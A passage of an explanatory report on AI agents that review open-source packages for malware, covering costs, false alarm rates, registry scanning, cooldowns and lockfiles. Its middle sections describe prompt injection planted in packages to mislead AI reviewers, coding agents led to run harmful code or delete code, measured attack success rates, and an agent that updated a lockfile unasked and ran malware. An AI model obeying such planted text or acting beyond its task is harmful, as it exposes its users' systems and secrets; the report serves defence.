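The reviewers used different models and read different packages, so the table shows only a rough range. Time is not a serious obstacle either. PyGuard took 34 seconds per package, and at that rate the whole tree would take nine and a half hours, or less if several copies run at once.

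A low bill can also mean that the reviewer skipped the largest files. When Noirot Ferrand and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna for a single verdict on each of their 512 very large files, the run cost $6.26, but the model could process only 70% of them. When CASHEWS prepared the files first, the model could process all of them for $12.07, which is still only about two cents per file.

Running a scanner with fixed rules first, and giving the model only what the scanner flags, would save more. Guo and colleagues suggest this in their npm comparison, with GuardDog as the first scanner. It doesn't look worth it for the booking product, because it would save at most a few dozen dollars per pass and GuardDog missed nearly a third of the newer attacks in PyGuard's test.

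### Keeping up with new releases

The first pass covers only the versions in today's lockfile. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues counted 1,596 releases over 37 days in the spring of 2025 among 584 Python packages that a multinational software company used in its products. At the same rate, the booking product's 1,000 packages would have about 74 releases a day, or 27,000 a year. Reading each one in full would cost about $670 a year at Datadog's median price and $1,940 at the 90th percentile.

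A project installs only some of the releases, so the developer doesn't have to read them all. If the team updates its lockfile once a month, it takes in at most 12,000 new versions a year, which would cost between $300 and $860 to review. The true number of versions would be lower, since many packages go months without a release.

Reading only the code that has changed since the last reviewed version, as Datadog does for upgrades, also saves money. Wyss and colleagues found that this removed about 95% of the text, but the cost would fall by less. In Datadog's estimates, a package with 17 times as much text costs only three times as much, so a large part of the price of a small package does not depend on its length. Reading only the changes would bring the price of a large package down to roughly that of a median one, but would save little on small packages.

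The third way to save money is to store verdicts. Datadog files each one under the package's hash, a short code computed from the contents. Identical packages have the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Before reading a package, the system looks up its hash and reuses any stored verdict instead of paying for another reading. If the company behind the booking product starts a second product that shares 800 of its 1,000 packages with the first, it pays for only 200 new readings, or $5 at the median price.

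Stored verdicts can also help with code that developers have copied into a larger file. After CASHEWS separates the bundled modules, a scanner can reuse its verdict on any module it has already reviewed in another package. This matters because one bundle in the test contained 2,840 modules.

A stored verdict is only as reliable as the model that gave it, and a mistake stays in the store until somebody repeats the review. At these prices, the booking product's developer could afford to discard all the verdicts and repeat the reviews whenever a much better model appears.

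### How many alarms to expect

Malicious packages are so rare that even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most alarms could be false. The number of false alarms for each real one depends on the false alarm rate *f*, the detection rate *d*, and the prevalence *p* (the share of packages that are malicious).

false alarms per real alarm = *f* × (1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*)

If one package in 10,000 is malicious, a reviewer with BewAIre's detection rate of 95.5% and an assumed false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 100 false alarms per 10,000 packages, or about 105 for each malicious package it catches. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 10 for each one it catches.

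At the 1% rate, the first pass over the booking product's 1,000 packages would produce about ten alarms, with roughly a one in eleven chance that any of them was real.

The prevalence of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result changes almost in proportion to it:

| Share of packages that are malicious | False alarms per real one, at a 1% rate | False alarms per real one, at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
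| 1 in 500 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,047 | 105 |

The measured rates of malicious releases among new uploads to PyPI are close to the rate in the top row. Montaruli and colleagues counted 216 malicious releases among 91,949, or one in 426. *MalGuard* (2025) reports 113 malicious packages among 64,348, or one in 569, though its researchers checked by hand only the packages their tool had flagged.

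But the booking product does not install random new uploads. Attackers publish many packages that hardly anyone downloads, whereas a dependency tree consists mostly of packages with established users. None of the 1,596 releases from the software company's dependencies was part of an attack. That sample is too small to prove that the prevalence is as low as one in 10,000, but even that figure may be an overestimate for updates, since it would mean almost three malicious releases among the 27,000 the booking product takes in each year. If the true prevalence is lower, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

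The table also treats the detection rate as fixed, although making a reviewer less suspicious usually lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Montaruli and colleagues measured this with a detector that uses decision trees instead of a language model. Set to a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 180 of the 216 malicious releases and raised 781 false alarms. Set to 0.1%, it caught 92 and raised 81 false alarms. The best language model reviewers, such as CHASE, have done better on known malware, but nobody has shown that they can do better on new attacks.

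### What zero false alarms in a test can show

Datadog's complete system raised no false alarms on its 690 test changes. Its false alarm rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely raises false alarms can easily raise none in a test of that size.

If a reviewer's true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* harmless changes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 690 changes, this chance is 50% at a rate of 0.1% and 5% at a rate of 0.43%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 0.4%.

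Some of the 690 changes were malicious, so fewer were harmless and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is higher. If half were malicious, the limit would be about 0.9%. The changes also came from pull requests, so packages might trigger more or fewer false alarms.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.43% and a prevalence of one in 10,000, the reviewer would raise 45 false alarms for each real one. The perfect test result is therefore compatible with a reviewer whose alarms are nearly all false. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Datadog would need to test about 3,000 harmless changes without a false alarm, and to show that it is below 0.01%, about 30,000.

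### PyPI's malware checks

In 2020 PyPI began automatically scanning uploads and warning its administrators about suspicious ones. One check looked for patterns in setup.py, a file that can run code during installation. According to Montaruli and colleagues, PyPI ended the project two years later because it produced an overwhelming number of false positives.

*Taming bad Python packages*, from the software security company Chainguard, found that that check flagged 99 of 168 malicious packages (58.9%), 14.9% of randomly chosen packages and 33.1% of popular ones. Chainguard assumed 20,000 releases a week, 20 of them malicious, and estimated that an analyst would have to deal with more than 4,000 false alarms a week. At the rate for random packages, there would be about 3,000, or some 250 for each real alarm. The booking product's 1,000 dependencies are mostly popular packages, so the check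 would have flagged around 330 of them.

In *Hunting malware on package repositories*, Vu, Newman and Meyers asked one of PyPI's administrators and a developer of the checks what a replacement would need, and learned that its false alarm rate would have to be "effectively zero". The administrators preferred to spend their time on other protections because they had too few people for their security work and most malicious packages reached few or no real users. Vu and colleagues also tried requiring several warnings before a tool flagged a package, but the tools missed most of the malware before the number of false alarms became manageable.

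Montaruli and colleagues cite earlier interviews which found that about 20 minutes a week are available for checking alerts and that each alert takes about a minute. That is enough time for 20 alerts a week, or 0.1% of some 20,000 weekly releases. A reviewer with a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 200 false alarms a week, ten times as many as could be checked.

Language models have greatly reduced the number of false alarms. PyGuard raised 14 on new PyPI packages, while the older tools that Guo and colleagues ran over the same period raised more than 7,342. But PyGuard's false alarm rate of about 0.17% would still be too high for administrators with 20 minutes a week.

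PyPI now relies largely on outside researchers to sort the alarms. They run their own scanners and report malicious packages to the registry. In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports and handled 66% of them within four hours (PyPI, 2025). According to Socket, administrators can also quarantine a project during an investigation, which stops most people from installing it. A false alarm does less harm if it leads to quarantine rather than deletion, because administrators can reverse a quarantine.

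### The time that checking takes

A single project has far fewer releases to check than a registry, so a higher false alarm rate is acceptable. For the software company, Montaruli and colleagues made their detector more sensitive, using a setting that caught about 90% of malicious releases on PyPI. It raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, which scales to about two a day for 1,000 packages.

The update reviewer built by Wyss and colleagues would probably interrupt the booking product's developer less often. In their live run, GPT-4o flagged seven of 7,661 updates. At that rate, 27,000 releases a year would produce about 25 alarms, or one every two weeks. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce 270 alarms a year.

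The workload depends on how long each alarm takes to check. At a minute each, even 270 alarms take less than five hours a year. But a minute may be enough only for the obvious cases. Of MalGuard's 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstration packages uploaded as tests, and six were pranks, such as one that kept displaying "Crazy Thursday". Other false alarms, such as the remote-control tools that MalTotal flagged, are harder to tell from malware. At half an hour each, 25 alarms take about 12 hours a year and 270 take 135 hours, more than three working weeks.

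Those 135 hours would cost far more than the $670 for reading all the updates. The imbalance was similar in MalTotal's search, where the model cost 22 cents for each repository it flagged, but two researchers with more than five years' experience each checked them all, and a third expert settled their disagreements. The booking product's developer may lack that expertise and would then have to learn what to look for or pay someone else to check.

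Fully automating a review can shift work to other people. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes a fully automatic system that scanned more than 20,000 new PyPI packages in four months. Its developers reported 32 packages to PyPI, whose security team confirmed 19. PyPI's staff also had to consider the reports on the other 13, which communicated over the network in ways that both malware and legitimate packages do.

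Agents can shorten the checks without replacing them. The defence company Helsing needs to approve several thousand packages, with regular updates. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes how a small model screens the code and a larger one examines what the first flags. The company tunes both to flag too much rather than too little. If both consider a package malicious, another agent collects background on it, such as its popularity and how well its developers maintain it, and a security engineer makes the final decision. Helsing says this has massively reduced review times but gives no figures.

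The developer can also postpone some of the checking. If the reviewer flags an update, the booking product can usually stay on the old version until somebody has time to look, which does no harm unless the update fixes a vulnerability. An alarm about a package already in the product is harder to postpone, because if it is real, the malicious code may already be running.

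## Packages written to mislead an AI reviewer

Besides code, a package contains explanations meant for people, which its author can word freely. A scanner with fixed rules ignores most of them, but a language model agent uses them to work out what the code is for. A malicious author can therefore make harmful code look reasonable by explaining it falsely.

An attacker can also include instructions to the model in a package, which is called prompt injection. The model receives both its user's instructions and the package's contents as text, so it may treat the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user.

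### Wrong verdicts and unwanted actions

Suppose a stranger takes over the package with the table of character sets and adds code that steals the tennis club's membership list, along with text meant to persuade an AI reviewer that the package is harmless. If the reviewer can only read, the worst it can do is call the package harmless. The club then installs the package, as it would have without a review. The review has made things worse only if the developer dropped other precautions because of it.

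If text in the package leads a reviewer that can run commands to run the package's code, the attack happens during the review, with whatever access the reviewer has. The club could lose its membership list to a package that the developer was only considering and would have turned down. If the reviewer works on the developer's own computer, the attacker may also get passwords that the booking site never had, which would leave the club worse off than if there had been no review.

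### What attackers have done so far

The clearest public case of text aimed at an AI reviewer is the malicious npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2. It imitated a popular plugin for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that version 1.2.1 contained text that was addressed to AI scanners and had no function in the program. Koi's scanner looks for such text and flagged the package because of it. Koi does not know whether the text fooled any other tool.

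The rest of the package was ordinary malware. Its install script collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings and sent them to the attacker. An automated analysis by the Open Source Security Foundation had flagged an earlier version in February 2024, but the vulnerability databases listed only that version. Almost two years later, npm had not removed any version, and the package had nearly 17,000 downloads. It had stayed available because nobody followed up on the first warning, not because it had misled a model.

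In July 2026 AWS warned that attackers now write malware to deceive AI reviewers as well as people. It expects prompt injection to become more common in malicious packages, but doesn't say how many already contain it. AWS also says that many malicious packages used to look suspicious because of their broken English and thin documentation, but attackers can now use AI to produce convincing documentation, project histories and maintainer profiles. These contain no instructions to the reviewer, so a defence against prompt injection would not stop them from being misleading.

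The evidence for unwanted actions comes mainly from a demonstration. In *Friendly Fire* (2026), a brief from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, coding agents asked to assess a library ran harmful code in it. The brief also mentions a real case from May 2026, in which the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added undisclosed text meant to make coding agents delete code. Claude Code detected the text and stopped, but other agents did not.

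### How well current models resist

In early 2026 VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer that published figures on prompt injection, and Anthropic's reports remain the most detailed source. Its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test in which the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its public competitions to try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and in 24% to 53% against most others.

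Results like these can become outdated quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the same test. By September, after Gray Swan had added newer attacks, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%. The later test also let an older model answer some requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

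Anthropic also reports a harder test, for which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios it would face in the test. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both with and without its probes, which inspect the material an agent retrieves and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering:

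| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Without probes, Opus 5 resisted 97% of the first attacker's attempts but only 9% of the stronger attacker's, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

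The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. With probes on, the first attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The attacker never succeeded in 22 of the 40 scenarios. Some tasks were evidently much safer than others, so a developer cannot assume that the average applies to a particular reviewer.

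When a request to Fable 5.1 looks as if it might help with hacking, a classifier passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without probes, attacks in the two coding tests succeeded only when Opus 4.8 answered. A request to inspect suspicious code might also trigger the classifier, and the tennis club's developer would then get a review from Opus 4.8, which is more easily misled.

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a realistic threat. It argues that real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is less reassuring for package review, because if the club uses a reviewer that anyone can buy, an attacker can test a package against the same product in private and publish it only once it passes.

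Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5.1 has had a successor since November, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Progress in cheaper models may matter more here, because an attacker who misleads the cheap model in a system like Datadog's never has to mislead the stronger agent. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in one such model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

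Nobody seems to expect complete protection against prompt injection soon. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though in office tasks rather than code review.

The laboratories' tests measure how often a model carries out an injected instruction, so they also omit how often it calls a malicious package benign. As a rough illustration, suppose every attacker added misleading text, and it worked 12.8% of the time, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 with probes. A reviewer that normally detects 95.5% of malicious packages would then detect about 83% (0.955 × (1 − 0.128)). The true effect could be much smaller or larger.

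### Reviewers that cannot run anything

The surest way to stop a reviewer from running a package's code is to give it no means of running code. It can still do most of a review by only reading code, as MalTotal's model does. The restriction is a bigger drawback when the reviewer is looking for accidental vulnerabilities, because confirming one often requires running the program to trigger it.

A reviewer that only reads can still be misled into a wrong verdict, and it can leak information if it has access to private files and the web. An agent such as CHASE needs some web access to look up addresses, so its operator should keep anything secret out of its reach. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, endorses monitoring any unattended agent, limiting its network access, giving it no passwords or keys, and running it in a container or virtual machine, which separates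 it from the rest of the computer. The same kind of isolation can protect the computer when the developer later installs the package.

Isolation can fail too. The AI Now Institute points to two vulnerabilities recorded in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026, although its demonstration did not involve a sandbox escape. An attacker would still need a second flaw to get out of the sandbox, and would find little of value inside it if the operator had followed Willison's advice.

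Many coding agents rely instead on a classifier that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. This is weaker because the agent can still do harm if the classifier misjudges a command. Such a classifier did not stop the agents in the institute's demonstration. Willison describes another attack in which the classifier allowed an agent to start malware. The agent then noticed the problem and tried to stop the malware, but the classifier blocked that command.

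The institute's own advice is stricter. It recommends that organisations with safety-critical systems let no agent read untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code, has access to sensitive systems or produces output that informs security decisions. Taken literally, the last condition rules out all reviewer agents, since their purpose is to inform security decisions. That may be right for a power company that would otherwise have experts read the code. But nobody at the tennis club would otherwise read it, and a reviewer with no permissions can still catch some attacks there, provided the developer does not take "benign" as proof of safety.

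### Fixed checks beside the model

A program that follows fixed rules will raise an alarm even if the package contains text written to mislead an AI reviewer. For example, the club could hold back any new package or update that has an install script until a person has looked at it. This rule would have stopped both eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 and plain-crypto-js. It would not have stopped the attack on event-stream, because that attack took effect when developers built a release.

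Fixed checks help against misleading text only if the model cannot overrule them. But then a person has to review every false alarm, and broad checks raise far too many, as PyPI's administrators found. Checks that the model cannot overrule should therefore be few and narrow, which leaves the model to judge most of the code.

Another kind of fixed check changes the model's input. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of models that look for vulnerabilities, found that defences written into the model's prompt gave only limited protection against attackers who adapt. Isolating parts of the system from one another and removing comments before the model read the code both worked much better. However, removing comments leaves the package's other text in place, and it may make the code harder to interpret, since MalTotal's results suggest that comments help a model understand what code is for.

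A reviewer could read each package twice, once with its comments and once without, and pass it to a person if the verdicts differ. At Datadog's median price, the second reading would add about $25 for a dependency tree of 1,000 packages. Both readings could still miss the same attack, so matching verdicts would not prove the package safe.

### Misleading text as a warning sign

An honest author has little reason to include text telling an AI reviewer what verdict to give, so a reviewer can treat such text as evidence against the package, as Koi's scanner does. The text is then risky for an attacker to include, because if it fails to persuade the reviewer, it may expose a package that would otherwise have passed.

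This works best against crude attempts. Text that reads like ordinary documentation is harder to recognise, and a false description of the code may contain nothing addressed to a reviewer. Anthropic's probes, which also look for suspicious text, cut the stronger attacker's successful attempts by four-fifths for Opus 5, but by only a fifth for Sonnet 5.

Some harmless packages would also trigger the alarm. Many projects now include instructions for coding agents, and tools for testing AI security may contain examples of prompt injection. Koi gives no false alarm rate for its method. It is probably safest to send a package containing such text to a person, without automatically calling it malicious. The reviewer should still check the rest of the package, because the text may distract from something worse.

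### People are deceived too

Attackers also deceive human reviewers and maintainers, as they did in the attacks on XZ Utils, debug, chalk and axios. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz Research that the attack on debug and chalk affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

Deceptions that work on people differ from those that work on models. A security engineer who found a note in a package saying that it was safe would probably become more suspicious. An attacker might need months to build that engineer's trust, and could not practise on an identical engineer first. With a model, an attacker can practise with little effort, and a deception that works once may work on every project that uses the same reviewer. But a model does not get bored after the five hundredth package, and nobody can wear it down with months of complaints, as happened to the maintainer of XZ Utils.

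No published study appears to have tested human reviewers and reviewer agents on the same packages, so it is unclear which are easier to deceive. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024) describes a manual evaluation of models' reports on 2,301 files that the models had scored as likely malware. This evaluation graded the models and did not measure how well people would have judged the files without the reports. The earlier evaluations that Ryan and colleagues summarise compare models with one another and with other tools.

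A human reviewer will not necessarily catch the agent's mistakes. The AI Now Institute cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, and warns that people pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval. If misleading text has shaped the agent's explanation of a package, a person who reads only that explanation may be misled too. The club's developer should therefore look at the flagged code itself. Checking a few of the packages the agent called benign would also help, because a package that successfully deceives the agent won't be flagged.

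## Between the review and the installation

After a reviewer agent calls a package benign, a package manager still has to download and install it. Several safeguards apply at this stage, and they matter most when the agent's verdict is wrong. Most of them are fixed rules that misleading text cannot affect.

Suppose the tennis club's coding agent chose a calendar package that depends on axios, and the agent installs it on 31 March 2026, while the harmful axios releases are on npm. The reviewer has missed the attack, so the club now relies on the other safeguards.

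### Lists of allowed packages

The club can limit the agent to an approved list of registries and packages. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, recommends such a list for all coding agents. It would stop the agent from installing an invented name that a stranger has registered, or a bait package like the one in the PromptMink campaign. But almost anyone's list would include axios, so the list doesn't help when an attacker takes over a trusted package.

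The agent also must not be able to ignore the list, so the package manager or the company's network should enforce it. An instruction in the agent's prompt would depend on the model's judgment, and GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* warns that an agent may download from a public registry even if the company normally uses a private copy. Sharma and colleagues describe an enforced check by Bagmar and Saraf that refuses pip install commands naming a misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable package. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks in its test.

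Package managers have also begun to block code from outside the registries. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm 12 does not fetch dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses unless the user allows it. Version 11 of pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, blocks unusual sources for transitive dependencies by default.

### Proof of who published a release

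An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can upload a release without using the project's normal release process. Two newer registry features can reveal this. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts releases from a particular automated process in the project's repository without the maintainer's password or token. A release can also carry provenance, a signed record of the process that built it.

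Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional policy that refuses a package version if an earlier version had stronger evidence of this kind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the policy on 41 malicious releases reconstructed from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. It flagged 17 of them, but attackers with the same access could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding the missing evidence. In a wider count of attacks on npm packages, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier evidence to compare with.

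The policy also blocks legitimate releases. When Santos-Grueiro used pnpm 10 to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, 16 installations failed. Fourteen of them failed because of semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version. The policy cannot distinguish a fix published by hand from a release from a stolen account. Comparing releases only within the same major version would allow such fixes, but it would also allow one of the two harmful axios releases.

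Even complete evidence shows only where a release came from. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the group behind a provenance standard, describes an attack on TanStack, a JavaScript project. The attackers got into TanStack's own release process and published to npm under the project's identity.

The registry's check can be faulty too. The security company Bloom found that npm's trusted publishing recognised a project's repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, so an attacker might not have needed to steal credentials. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the affected packages had more than 10 million downloads in total. GitHub, which runs npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Later that month, GitHub also made unused trusted publishing configurations expire after 48 hours,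 according to *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026).

### Waiting before installing

A cooldown makes the package manager ignore a new version until a set time after its release, to give people time to find any malicious code. Many attacks end quickly. The harmful versions of debug and chalk were public for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, but still reached roughly one in ten cloud environments. The axios releases lasted about four hours. A one-day cooldown would have given the club's agent the previous version of axios.

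Several people have counted how many past attacks a cooldown would have stopped. Santos-Grueiro did so for the same 41 releases. William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, examined ten attacks, and *On Dependency Cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes his results. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash) has the longest list, with 21 incidents.

| Count | What it covers | Cooldown | Stopped |
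|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 releases published with stolen credentials | 1 day | 36 |
| Woodruff | 10 attacks | 7 days | 8 |
| Woodruff | 10 attacks | 14 days | 9 |
| daniakash | 21 widely reported incidents | 7 days | 11 |

The last count looks low because five of its incidents, such as the accidental Log4Shell flaw, did not involve a malicious package. A week's wait would have stopped 11 of the other 16. At least six of those 11 attacks ended within a day and at least eight within two days. One lasted about five days, so a three-day cooldown would not have stopped it.

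Cooldowns do little against patient attackers. The harmful version of flatmap-stream was on npm for 52 days, longer than most projects would wait. A cooldown also fails if an outside server controls the package's behaviour. All of these counts leave out undiscovered attacks.

A cooldown is a fixed rule, and most package managers now offer one, but the defaults differ:

| Tool | Default wait | Option to set a wait |
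|---|---|---|
| npm | None | Since February 2026 |
| pnpm | One day, since version 11 | Since September 2025 |
| pip | None | Since January 2026 |
| uv | None | Since December 2025 for a period such as one week |
| Dependabot | Three days, since July 2026 | Since July 2025 |

The dates for the options come from *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026). According to Stéphane Robert, who writes about software operations, npm's wait was still off by default in July 2026.

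pnpm's default is weaker than the one-day rule that Santos-Grueiro tested. If no older version fits the project's requirements, pnpm installs the new one anyway. In recent versions, a cooldown that the user sets explicitly has no such exception.

Dependabot is GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot's three-day wait delays only the pull requests that the tool itself opens. If the club's coding agent ran npm with the default settings, it could install a release that was a few minutes old. Nesbitt suggests that agents wait 24 to 72 hours.

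Few projects had a cooldown before it became Dependabot's default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found a cooldown in 135 of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. The most common length was seven days. One further project had misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown had no effect. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that an old copy of pnpm also did not apply a cooldown setting in an attack on the Nx project.

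A company can avoid such mistakes by applying the rule on a server between its computers and the registries. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes one with a seven-day wait for npm and PyPI. In its first twelve days, the server refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases of well-known packages. About six refusals a day for the whole company seems a modest inconvenience if an older version will do.

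### Whether anyone looks during the wait

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns work only because other people install new releases first and suffer the consequences. If everybody waited a week, some attacks might come to light a week later. insanitybit makes the related point that Woodruff's figures reflect a time when most people did not wait.

The objection is partly right. Freund noticed the XZ Utils backdoor because it slowed down logins, and a discovery like that requires somebody to run the harmful code. But people often install packages without examining them, and the attack on event-stream went unnoticed for weeks even though the package was popular. Scanners can find harmful code before it harms anyone. Datadog's reviewer flagged the malicious node-ipc release within five minutes, and npm has scanned packages on publication since July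 2026.

A cooldown is therefore most useful if somebody reads new releases as they appear, which reviewer agents can do for a few cents per package. The club benefits even if others run the agents, as long as someone finds the attack, reports it, and gets the registry to remove the release before the cooldown ends.

Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every release for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release during that time, and the registry could notify the project's maintainers, who would recognise an upload they had not made. The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar, and its packages usually wait two to ten days before moving to its testing version.

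This would be better than leaving each project to set its own cooldown, because it would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and a developer could not bypass it by accident by running a single command outside the project. But the registry would need a quick way to release urgent fixes, and someone would have to pay for it. Paterson suggests charging companies that want a faster review.

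### The latest version or an older one

Cooldowns conflict with YUL, the tool Sharma and colleagues built to stop agents from choosing outdated versions. Whenever an agent tries to change a manifest or run a package manager command, YUL automatically looks up each package in the registry. If the agent has chosen an old version or a nonexistent package, YUL blocks the change and reports what to fix to the agent.

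The check does not depend on a model's judgment, and it usually works. When Claude Opus 5.5 first chose an old version, the agent ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figure was 52 of 54. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection, partly because the message mentioned versions newer than the model's training data. In two of those runs, it never accepted the correction. A model that has learned to distrust instructions from unknown sources may also distrust a genuine safeguard, unless the agent's software identifies the message's source. Claude Code identifies the source, and Opus 5.5 raised no such suspicion.

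On the day of the axios attack, YUL would have steered the club's agent towards the harmful release. A week later, the agent could have used YUL safely, but a strict seven-day cooldown would still have blocked any release from the past few days. An agent subject to both rules might have no version it can install, because YUL rejects every version except the latest and the cooldown rejects the latest if it is less than seven days old.

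The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, sides with YUL. Its guide for AI code assistants, which Sharma and colleagues cite, recommends telling the agent to "prefer the latest stable release". CISA, a government agency, gave the opposite advice in an emergency when it told users of XZ Utils to go back to an earlier version.

A cooldown protects against new malware, but Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that waiting does nothing about accidental vulnerabilities in versions that are already public. YUL protects against these old flaws. Sharma and colleagues note that a cooldown also lengthens the time a project spends on an outdated version.

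The conflict is small, though, because the agents in the YUL experiment often chose versions several major releases behind, and a week's delay would matter little by comparison. The club could change YUL's rule from "the latest release" to "the latest release that is at least a week old", which would remove most of the outdated choices and still keep out most short-lived attacks.

The remaining problem is a security fix that came out yesterday. Package managers and update tools handle this in several ways:

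- Dependabot opens pull requests for security updates immediately, and turns off any cooldown in pnpm or Yarn that would block the fix.
- Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package if the version in the lockfile has a published advisory against it.
- In the test version of Cargo, the package manager for Rust, a developer can request one exact version despite the cooldown, and the lockfile records the choice.
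- npm and pnpm let a project list packages that are exempt.

The first two are safer for agents because they depend on a published advisory. If the agent could exempt any release whose description mentioned a security fix, an attacker would only need to write a convincing description. But an automatic exemption would miss any fix released without an advisory. A permanent exemption is riskier still, since it would also let through the next harmful release of that package.

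People have also had less time to examine an exempt release. Before installing one, the club could have the reviewer agent read the changes, which takes minutes instead of days.

### Installing exactly what the lockfile lists

If the club's project already has a lockfile, the package manager can install the exact versions it lists and ignore anything newer. Lockfiles usually record a hash of each package's contents, so the package manager can detect if a file has changed. pnpm now stops the installation if the contents don't match the hash, and rejects entries that lack one. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so an attacker can't add a harmful file to an old, trusted version.

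A lockfile would have protected projects that already used event-stream from the harmful version of flatmap-stream, as long as nobody updated the lockfile. It does not protect a project if the recorded version is malicious, and it keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates the file.

A lockfile also fails to protect a project if an agent changes it unasked. GitGuardian investigated one such case during an attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for using language models. A coding agent updated the lockfile of an experimental project that depended on LiteLLM, and the update downloaded and ran the malware. The project was outside the company's normal monitoring, so the company noticed only because the computer was unusually busy.

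Nesbitt therefore advises that agents install exactly what the lockfile lists and update it only when asked. If a task requires a new package, the agent should propose the change to the lockfile and wait for a review before installing anything. An instruction to do this relies on the model's judgment, but running the package manager in a mode that blocks changes to the lockfile does not.

### Blocking install scripts

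The axios attack relied on an install script in plain-crypto-js. Since version 12, released on 8 July 2026, npm skips install scripts from dependencies unless the project has approved them. pnpm made the same change in January 2025. pip can still run a package's code while installing it, unless the user tells it to accept only prebuilt packages.

Blocking install scripts stops a very common kind of attack. Gooding reports in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) that almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. But blocking these scripts would not have helped against the malicious code in debug and chalk, which ran when a website loaded the packages and changed cryptocurrency addresses in the visitor's browser.

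Some packages need their scripts, for example to build a component for a particular kind of computer. npm skips the script with a warning and reports a successful installation, so the developer may discover the problem only when the program fails. The developer can then approve the script, but npm's approval tool shows the command that the script runs, not what the command does. A reviewer agent could help at this point by reading the script.

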